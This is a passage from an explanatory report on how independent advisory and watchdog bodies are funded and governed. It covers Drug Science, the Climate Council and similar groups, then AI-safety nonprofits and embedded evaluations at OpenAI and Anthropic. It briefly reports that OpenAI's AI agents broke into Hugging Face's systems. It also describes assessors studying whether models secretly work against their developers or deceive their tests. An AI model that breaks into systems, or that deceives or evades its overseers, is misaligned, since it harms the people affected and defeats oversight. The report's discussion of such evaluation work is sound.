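| Independent SAGE | Members' gifts and crowdfunding | – | Members and the public | The Citizens | Small support team from the host | Dormant |
| Vaccine Integrity Project | Philanthropy | – | Philanthropy, including a foundation grant | University of Minnesota | Some university staff | Active |
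| Moss's climate committee | Columbia University, New York State and the American Meteorological Society | None | The same three | Columbia University | Host's staff | Closed |
| The Nature Record | Foundations | – | Walton Family and Doris Duke foundations, among others | Resources Legacy Fund | – | Active |
| Independent census committee | Host's support | – | – | National Conference on Citizenship | Host's staff | Active |

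Drug Science and the Climate Council are registered charities and publish yearly accounts. The other six have worked through larger host organisations, so their costs are part of the hosts' spending and are harder to find.

Both charities are companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise only a token sum if it closes with debts (£1 each at Drug Science and up to A$10 at the Climate Council). Nobody can buy control of it or take out its profits. It can also be quick to set up. The Australian Business Register's *Current details for ABN 52 165 914 303* dates the Climate Council's registration to 20 September 2013, the day after the minister closed the Climate Commission. But a new company needs accountants, insurance and an office, most of which a host already has. Setup and administration took 19% of the council's spending in its first financial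 year (Climate Council, 2014).

### From one patron to an industry

Toby Jackson, the hedge fund manager who backed David Nutt's drugs committee, promised it £150,000 a year. Nutt told Corbyn in January 2010 that the money was secure for three years and that public donations would supplement it. Relying on a single patron is the fastest way to fund a rival body, since Nutt had to persuade only one person and could launch within three months of his dismissal. Jackson also had no obvious stake in how the committee ranked drugs. But a body with one patron can't easily risk offending him, and it may have to close if he loses interest.

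The committee registered as a charity in January 2013, just as the three years were ending, according to OpenCharities' *DRUGSCIENCE LTD*. By the early 2020s, much of its money came from companies that sold medical cannabis. According to Drug Science's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022), they contributed £1.6 million to the first three years of its patient registry, more than three times what Jackson had promised. The registry's partners have included Khiron, Ethypharm and Grow Pharma. The registry's fund received about half of the charity's income in each of the two years to June 2022.

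Most of DrugScience's income for 2021–22 came from "educational grants", but the Charity Commission's *Financial history DRUGSCIENCE LTD* includes these under "donations and legacies". That category totals about £989,000, almost all of the charity's income for the year. The charity's own accounts divide it into £929,739 of educational grants and £59,336 of donations.

Drug Science has also set up a consultancy, Drug Science Trading, which advises companies on medical cannabis and psychedelic research and gives its surplus to the charity. Psychedelics have since overtaken cannabis as a source of income. In Drug Science's *Unaudited Financial Statements 30 June 2025* (2025), the fund for its working group on medical psychedelics took in £166,058, or 44% of the year's income, while the cannabis registry took in £16,550. The working group includes industry representatives, but the accounts do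 not name the fund's donors, so it is unclear how much of the money came from companies.

The charity has several safeguards. Its trustees are unpaid and follow a conflicts of interest policy. An independent examiner reviews its accounts, although this is a lighter check than an audit. Its cannabis working group includes doctors and patients' representatives as well as companies, and one of its aims is to make links with industry more transparent.

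These measures can stop a trustee from profiting personally, but they do little about the charity's dependence on company money. Drug Science was studying whether cannabis medicines work while the companies that sold them paid for the study, and it could have lost the next contract if the results were disappointing. That does not mean the companies changed its conclusions. Nutt was criticising the law on cannabis before he founded the committee, and the companies may have chosen to support a charity that already agreed with them. Readers still have good reason to want someone else to check the registry's findings by repeating the research.

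Relying on one industry also threatens the charity's survival. Its income fell from £998,766 in 2021–22 to £380,127 in 2024–25, a drop of 62%. In the latest year it spent £255,395 more than it received, and its staff fell from five to three. It still had net assets of £692,008 in June 2025, but £420,837 of that was money owed by other companies in its group. Its £288,921 in cash would last about five and a half months at that year's rate of spending.

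The trustees report no serious doubt about the charity's ability to continue. They estimate its core costs at about £80,000 a year, so it could carry on as a much smaller organisation. They say they are still looking for funding "not dependent on a particular sector alone".

### From small gifts to large ones

The Climate Council began with thousands of small donations. Its income in 2024–25, not adjusted for inflation, was more than six times the average annual budget of A$1.4 million of the Climate Commission, the official body it replaced.

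| Year to June | Income (A$ million) | Spending (A$ million) | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2.1 | 0.9 | – |
| 2015 | 1.9 | 1.7 | – |
| 2017 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 2018 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 21 |
| 2019 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 25 |
| 2020 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 2021 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 41 |
| 2022 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 43 |
| 2023 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 44 |
| 2024 | 7.4 | 8.9 | – |
| 2025 | 9.0 | 8.0 | – |

The income figures for 2014 and 2015 cover donations only. Those for 2017 to 2023 come from CivicGraph's *Climate Council of Australia Limited*, which compiles charities' filings with the Australian regulator. The figures for the last two years come from the council's annual report.

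Small donations protect a body's independence because no single donor can threaten to close it, but they are hard to sustain. More than 16,000 people gave to the Climate Council in its first financial year and only about 7,500 in its second (Climate Council, 2015). The council made up some of the loss by persuading people to give every month. It had 1,800 regular donors in 2014, 2,600 in 2015 and 5,300 in 2024–25. Donations have been tax deductible since August 2015 (Climate Council, *About Us*), which probably also helped.

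Small gifts no longer seem to provide most of the Climate Council's money. In 2024–25, 5,800 people answered an appeal or made a general donation, in addition to the council's regular donors. In the early years, regular donors gave an average of A$31 a month and the average single gift was A$80. At those rates, the two groups would have given about A$2.4 million of the A$9.0 million the council received in 2024–25. Even if both averages had doubled, they would have given only slightly more than half. The council attributes the year's growth partly to larger gifts and bequests, and thanks 36 major donors by name, including the European Climate Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation and the trading firm Optiver.

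Some people connected with these donors have also helped to run the council. Carol Schwartz chairs both the council and Equity Trustees, which manages the Robert Hicks Foundation, one of the council's longest-standing donors. Robert Purves sat on the board in the first year while his environmental fund was a major donor. Many charities have such links, and the council publishes its own. But its description of itself as "100% independent and community-funded" leaves out how much it appears to depend on a few dozen large donors.

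Climate Council's fundraising expenses also rose, from A$397,538 to A$952,860 in a year, while donations fell from A$7.5 million to A$6.9 million, according to its *Financial report for the year ended 30 June 2023* (2023). Some of the fundraising spending may have brought in money later. The council ran deficits in 2022–23 and 2023–24, the second of about A$1.5 million, before returning to surplus in 2024–25. It could absorb the losses because it had A$6.1 million in reserve in June 2023, about nine months' spending.

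### Advocacy groups as hosts

The particle panel and Independent SAGE avoided most of these costs because their members worked unpaid and advocacy groups organised their meetings. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), the panel's host, now offers other dismissed advisers guidance on working cheaply. It suggests meeting online or borrowing a room from a member's university, a library or a partner organisation. It also asks former federal employees familiar with advisory committees to volunteer as organisers.

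The main risk to independence is the host's politics. UCS accuses the Trump administration of "relentlessly attacking science" on the same web page that offers help to dismissed advisers. A reader who supports the administration may assume that any panel UCS hosts was set up to attack it. The particle panel could reply that the EPA had chosen its members, but a panel recruited by UCS could not. UCS recommends using the government's own disclosure form to check new members for conflicts of interest, but the form does not cover the host's interests.

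The campaign group The Citizens hosted Independent SAGE. It ran the advisory body's broadcasts, website and social media, helped to launch its reports and handled enquiries from journalists. Members gave The Citizens small sums towards this work, and it raised more through crowdfunding. Both organisations say The Citizens had no input into the reports or advice.

That may well be true, but a host that runs a group's publicity can still affect what the public hears by giving one report more attention than another or choosing which interview requests to pass on. The two organisations also describe their relationship differently. Independent SAGE calls The Citizens a founding partner and stresses that the two are separate. The Citizens says it launched Independent SAGE itself, "as an emergency response" to government secrecy, although David King is usually credited with convening the group.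 A written agreement on who controls the website, the mailing list and contact with the press would deal with most of these worries.

This model depends on goodwill. The scientists in Independent SAGE gave hours every week for more than three and a half years, which few people with full-time jobs can do indefinitely. A host may also move on to another campaign, leaving the group to find new staff or learn to run its own broadcasts.

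### A university and its donors

Being based at the University of Minnesota gave the Vaccine Integrity Project a legal home, a press office and an academic reputation from the start. In February 2026, the project said philanthropy would pay for its second round of reviews.

The foundation that supported the 2025 review had no role in the research, and its grant created a much smaller conflict of interest than money from a vaccine manufacturer would have. A foundation can still influence a project by choosing which subjects to fund, but the review's public protocol would make it hard for a donor to change the methods unnoticed.

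A host university can expose an advisory body to political pressure as well as protect it. American research universities rely heavily on federal grants, so a government that disliked one centre's work could put pressure on the whole institution. An independent charity such as the Climate Council avoids this risk because it has no parent organisation.

The project's work also never ends, because each winter brings new vaccine data. Foundations often prefer starting projects to funding them year after year, and researchers who donated their time in an emergency may not do so every summer. The "durable" process the project has promised would require long-term grants or salaries for the reviewers.

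### When closing is not failure

The particle panel had only one question to answer. Once it had published its advice, staying open would have added little until the EPA had new evidence to review. Richard Moss's climate committee also closed when it finished its report. Members who wanted to continue founded a separate network, so the committee did not need a new purpose.

Independent SAGE is harder to judge because nobody could say exactly when its task was over. Its members are unpaid, so keeping the group dormant costs very little, and they could respond quickly to another emergency. But they would have to rebuild the support team, and the longer the group is inactive, the fewer members are likely to be free to return.

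An advisory body fails if it closes while its work is still needed. For example, the Vaccine Integrity Project would leave a gap in vaccine advice if it ran out of money before the government had a working ACIP again.

A body can also survive without continuing its original work. Drug Science has lasted almost 17 years, but its recent accounts are mostly about cannabis and psychedelic medicines, whereas Nutt's committee became known for comparing the harms of drugs. The change may be worthwhile, since patients need evidence on those medicines, but it makes the charity's age alone poor evidence that independent advice on drug harms can pay for itself.

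### Does fundraising lead to campaigning?

A body that has to raise money every year needs to show donors results, and a campaign victory is easier to describe than a careful review. The Climate Council's history fits this idea in several ways.

- In 2016 supporters paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement about the Great Barrier Reef, signed by 56 scientists. Climate Council's *Annual Report 2015-16* presents the Queensland environment minister's quick response as a result. This was only the council's third year, when it still described itself mainly as a source of information.
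- Income rose by almost two thirds in 2019–20, the year in which the council adopted its mission to "catalyse climate action".
- The council then hired more people, and employment now takes 69% of its spending. A large payroll makes it harder to give up any activity that donors like.
- The 2024–25 report tells donors "you drove real change" and lists a A$2.3 billion battery subsidy among the results.

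The timing in 2019–20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Black Summer bushfires happened that year. The fires may have led people to give, and may also have convinced the councillors that information was no longer enough. Campaigning has not reliably brought in more money since then. The council was openly campaigning in 2022–23 and 2023–24, and its income fell in both years.

Secure funding did not stop the council from campaigning. The Robert Hicks Foundation first funded one project and has since given the council long-term support to use as it likes. Amanda McKenzie, the chief executive, says this money freed the council to be "brave and bold". If the council campaigned mainly because it relied on yearly fundraising appeals, this support should have made it more cautious.

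Independent SAGE is a stronger counterexample because it had no salaries to pay and needed little money, yet it called for "zero Covid" within two months of its first meeting. Its members campaigned because they thought the government's policy was causing deaths. Drug Science has also lobbied, for easier access to psychedelic medicines, though it gets little of its money from public appeals.

Founders of rival bodies often have strong views from the beginning, so the need to raise money is not the main reason these bodies campaign. But it probably makes campaigning harder to stop, because a body that attracts donors by promising political change may lose them if it returns to neutral reviews. A body can reduce this pressure by raising money for a particular review before anyone knows what it will find, but its staff then have no guarantee of a job when the review is finished.

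## Organisations founded by people who left AI laboratories

People who leave AI companies also need donors and hosts, but their former employers are private firms, not governments. The best-known laboratories are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three employ researchers to study how their systems could do harm, and some of those researchers left publicly in 2026. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind that summer, objecting that Google had licensed its technology to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In September Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Two senior Anthropic researchers who stayed said publicly that he was right on several points. OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person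 mission alignment team by February (Tech Brew, 2026), and in October it dismissed three safety researchers.

### The first nonprofits

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a few months later. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. Christiano wanted to concentrate on theory. ARC's first report, published that December, was about how to elicit an AI system's knowledge. ARC's early donors included Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

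Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when Google forced her out during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Exactly a year later, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter what DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) calls "Big Tech's pervasive influence" on AI. DAIR does research with the communities that AI affects. One early project used satellite images to study racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods, according to DAIR's nonprofit host, Code for Science & Society.

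The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) reported that DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations. The first donors were the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more. Gebru did not want to rely on such grants for long, and planned to earn a growing share of the institute's income from consulting on AI ethics.

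METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of ARC. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built a team there to test AI models, and it became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It aims to find out what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Why donate?* lists its main results. One study found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. (By November 2026 METR was reporting a doubling about every 3.6 months.) In a randomised trial, METR also found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

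### A forecaster and an auditor's standard-setter

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. He thought the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) and was not ready for the consequences. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish.

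Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. The first, AI 2027, had two endings, one in which companies and countries race ahead and one in which they slow down. In a funding appeal on Manifund, the team considered adding a later ending to make clear that it was not confident AGI would arrive by 2027. The second, AI 2040, is a policy proposal, which the project's donation page describes as a joint American and Chinese effort to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

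Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where his last role was advising on how the company and the world should prepare for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that when he resigned in October 2024, he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. AVERI wants outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims, as accountants check their finances. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes Brundage as saying that companies now "kind of write their own rules".

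AVERI is planning some pilot audits but does not intend to become an auditing firm. Its main product so far is a long paper by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors, which proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the tests companies already commission. Level 4 would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. AVERI staff also helped write a first standard for evaluators, which Brundage calls only a "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*.

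### Sampura Research and the people dismissed in October

The newest of the organisations, Sampura Research, became public in August 2026. Its founder, Rishub Jain, had worked on safety at Google DeepMind since 2023. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that people and AI together were modestly better than AI alone at spotting flaws in AI systems. Some of his colleagues lost interest, but Jain thought the idea deserved more work and pursued it in his spare time. He left the company in May 2026. He had also joined a union drive and warned about military uses of AI, but the nonprofit came out of the research.

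Jain and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, also formerly of Google, are building a "judge" that combines human and automated checks on an AI system's behaviour. They plan to publish a leaderboard comparing the judge with people and with AI working alone, and accept that AI alone may do best. They have raised $6.5 million, and donors have pledged another $4.2 million.

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, are not known to have founded an organisation by early December. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Two months is a short time, although David Nutt and Australia's climate commissioners both took less than three to found their organisations.

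### Which of them resemble an advisory body

| Organisation | Main work | Like an official advisory body? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing models and assessing companies' risks | Mostly |
| AVERI | Setting standards for audits | Partly |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting and policy proposals | Partly |
| ARC | Theoretical research | No |
| Sampura Research | Research on human oversight | No |
| DAIR | Research and public criticism | No |

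METR comes closest to being a rival advisory body because it assesses evidence on questions that companies and governments have to decide, and publishes the results for them. It is more like the Vaccine Integrity Project than Independent SAGE, since it mostly reports on risks and leaves policy to others. But METR produces much of its own evidence, whereas a committee such as CASAC reviews other people's studies.

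AVERI advises on how others should do the checking. Brundage's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American companies and was created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The board has legal powers, but AVERI expects to use only "soft pressure". The AI Futures Project gives governments recommendations, as Independent SAGE did, but a small staff writes its scenarios and no panel of specialists has to agree on them.

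None of the six organisations replaced a public committee. Christiano, Brundage and the others left company teams that advised managers, so they had no charter or public procedure to copy, whereas the dismissed particle panel copied the EPA's. METR is also not a rival to government. Britain's AI Security Institute, an official body that tests AI models, is one of its donors, and METR has a contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

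### Anthropic and the choice to compete

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over similar safety concerns, but in 2021 they founded a competitor, Anthropic. The government experts in earlier cases could not compete with their former employers in this way. A dismissed vaccine adviser, for example, cannot set up a second health department.

When Coxon resigned, he said Anthropic reasons that no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. A company that builds its own models can decide how to train them and when to release them, whereas METR can only report its findings and hope that somebody acts on them.

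The drawback of this choice is that Anthropic has to keep up with its competitors. Coxon said its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both men still work there, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Nolan also reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which will give it many more investors to satisfy.

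Investors put far more money into new AI companies than donors give to new organisations that scrutinise the industry. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first round, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than 250 times what AVERI had raised at its launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that two researchers who left Anthropic in December 2025 raised $200 million for their company, Mirendil, before it had a product. This funding gap makes it harder for the nonprofits to hire, because few people have the mix of skills that AI auditing needs and the companies they would audit can offer them much higher pay.

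### Who pays for the nonprofits

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. It names eight donors, including Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and the AI Underwriting Company, and says that none provides a majority of its funding. The AI Underwriting Company is a specialist insurer that writes its own standards for AI, so it would benefit if audits became routine, though strict audits might serve it better than lenient ones.

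According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepts no cash from the developers of the most advanced models but does accept credits for using those models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines have offered such credits. AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of AI companies who are not executives.

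METR received its first large grant in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. It shared the grant with RAND, an American research institute, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

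Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety philanthropy. Most of the money it distributes comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who made their fortune from Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That is 72% of the roughly $554 million total for all the funders the bulletin lists, though many of the figures are guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. An older estimate, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, was that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety.

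The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 imply that Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%, although its giving would rise to $1 billion. Part of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It gave nothing to the field in 2025, but the bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026, which would make the field more dependent on a laboratory.

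The six organisations differ in how much they rely on Coefficient. It is funding Sampura's first 18 months and is one of AVERI's eight named donors. METR does not name it as a supporter, the AI Futures Project gets most of its money elsewhere, and DAIR's first funding came from a different set of foundations. Some related groups rely on it more. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient gave Epoch, which studies trends in AI, $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

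### Shared donors, staff and outlook

Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) quotes an article in which Gebru wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". Antagonising a possible funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI called in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. According to the article, much of the next money for such work will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. One estimate puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. If share prices fell, the budget for checking AI companies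 would shrink, possibly just when the companies were under the most pressure to cut corners.

This is mainly a concern for the future, because most of Coefficient's money still comes from Facebook. But the link to the laboratories goes back to at least 2021, when Anthropic's first investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (who funds Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn (who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund). Between them, the three men help fund METR, AVERI and the AI Futures Project.

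Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replies that government moves too slowly to build safeguards and that the laboratories should not regulate themselves, so philanthropy has to pay for the work until regulators are ready. He also says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". His first point is a good reason for donors to pay for outside scrutiny, but it does not address the worry that some donors have a financial interest in the result.

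Depending on a single funder causes trouble even if the funder has no such interest. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He argues that one programme officer's decision can determine whether a group survives, and that a funder's blind spots become the whole field's. Lewars acknowledges that he advises large donors for a living, so he would gain if there were more of them. He also concedes that a harmful project is more likely to find a backer when there are more funders.

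Coefficient Giving accepts much of this. It has said that other donors could correct its blind spots, and that many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. But Lewars's solution includes new foundations for each of Anthropic's co-founders, which would make the field less reliant on Coefficient but tie it more closely to a company it is supposed to judge.

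Sampura's origins show how a funder can shape the field without improper pressure. Jain first asked Coefficient for a small grant to cover research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious plan. This was good for Jain, but a researcher whose idea did not appeal to the staff would have had few other places to go.

The field is small, and the organisations also share staff. According to The Next Web, Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and investigated the July incident with two METR researchers. METR now lists him among its technical staff. Much of former employees' value as critics comes from knowing which questions to ask a laboratory, but they may also go easy on old colleagues or on a company they might want to work for again.

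These organisations can share the laboratories' outlook without being lenient towards them. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and many people inside the laboratories believe the same. The AI Futures Project starts from that belief and asks for a delay that would cost the laboratories a great deal of money. The greater danger is that everyone studies the same risks and neglects others. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, through biased systems, the exploitation of workers who help train them and the concentration of power in a few companies. Of the six organisations, only DAIR puts these problems first. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, also doubts the value of general tests such as the one Sampura plans. Regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and she thinks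 safety researchers should likewise test AI in the ways people use it.

The nonprofits answer the charge of divided loyalty mainly by restricting whose money they take. Barnes once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR was open to donations from laboratory employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half its funding. METR has since barred all donations from employees of the leading AI companies, and it promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on those companies. FAR.AI, another safety research group, accepts some income from AI developers but caps it at 10% of its yearly revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

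METR's rule is the strictest, which suits an organisation that judges particular companies, because an employee who owns shares in a laboratory could lose money if METR published an unfavourable report on it. AVERI can more easily justify taking employees' gifts while it only writes standards, but its pilot audits would weaken that justification. Neither organisation refuses free use of the companies' models. METR describes the free use it receives as "significant". Without it, METR would have to raise money to pay for access or run fewer tests.

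## What access and standing the AI organisations have

METR and similar groups can test any AI model that the public can use, but they need a company's permission to learn how it trains its models or what the models do inside the company before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished product is not enough. Some of the worst risks, it says, may arise while a company is using a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, had an interest in the argument because it wanted to do this inside work itself. But it had a good example in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the attack happened much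 too early in development for a final test to catch.

The proposed remedy is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns.

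### A promise and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" "a great idea". Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs. Wang said that an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it accidentally and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much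 to outside safety organisations.

Koch and his co-authors, who include the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, support AI whistleblowers and side with the three dismissed employees. OpenAI had published no evidence that would settle the dispute. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees wary of outside evaluators, who may then learn little from the interviews they are allowed to hold.

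### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Only one of the four, METR, is among the six nonprofits compared in the previous section.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
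| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

OpenAI decides whom Apollo's team may talk to. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

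OpenAI can also remove confidential information before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar the company from asking Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps careless remarks out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block a well-founded warning that only an insider could give. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

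Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise in internal use, the public will not see the results that most need inside access. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends.

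Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported a further complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That might leave Apollo unable to answer its main question.

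OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the pledge, since few employees have to work without access to the company's messages or only with colleagues on a permitted list. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why it promised more in September. The assessors' right to describe the limits on their work is the most useful protection for readers. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

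### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR had already worked inside Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

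METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks:

- In the main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
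- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than others.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

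Inside access also let METR find a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately, which outside testing could not have revealed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

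METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also says they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She thought Anthropic had met its definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress about twice as fast as before, with AI as a plausible cause. The published scores give readers some evidence of the speed, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons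 for thinking that AI was the main cause.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the result unsurprising and would have liked fewer redactions. He backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see evidence that METR could not publish.

METR's access had other limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had let the evaluators use their most capable internal models, but again decided what confidential information could be made public.

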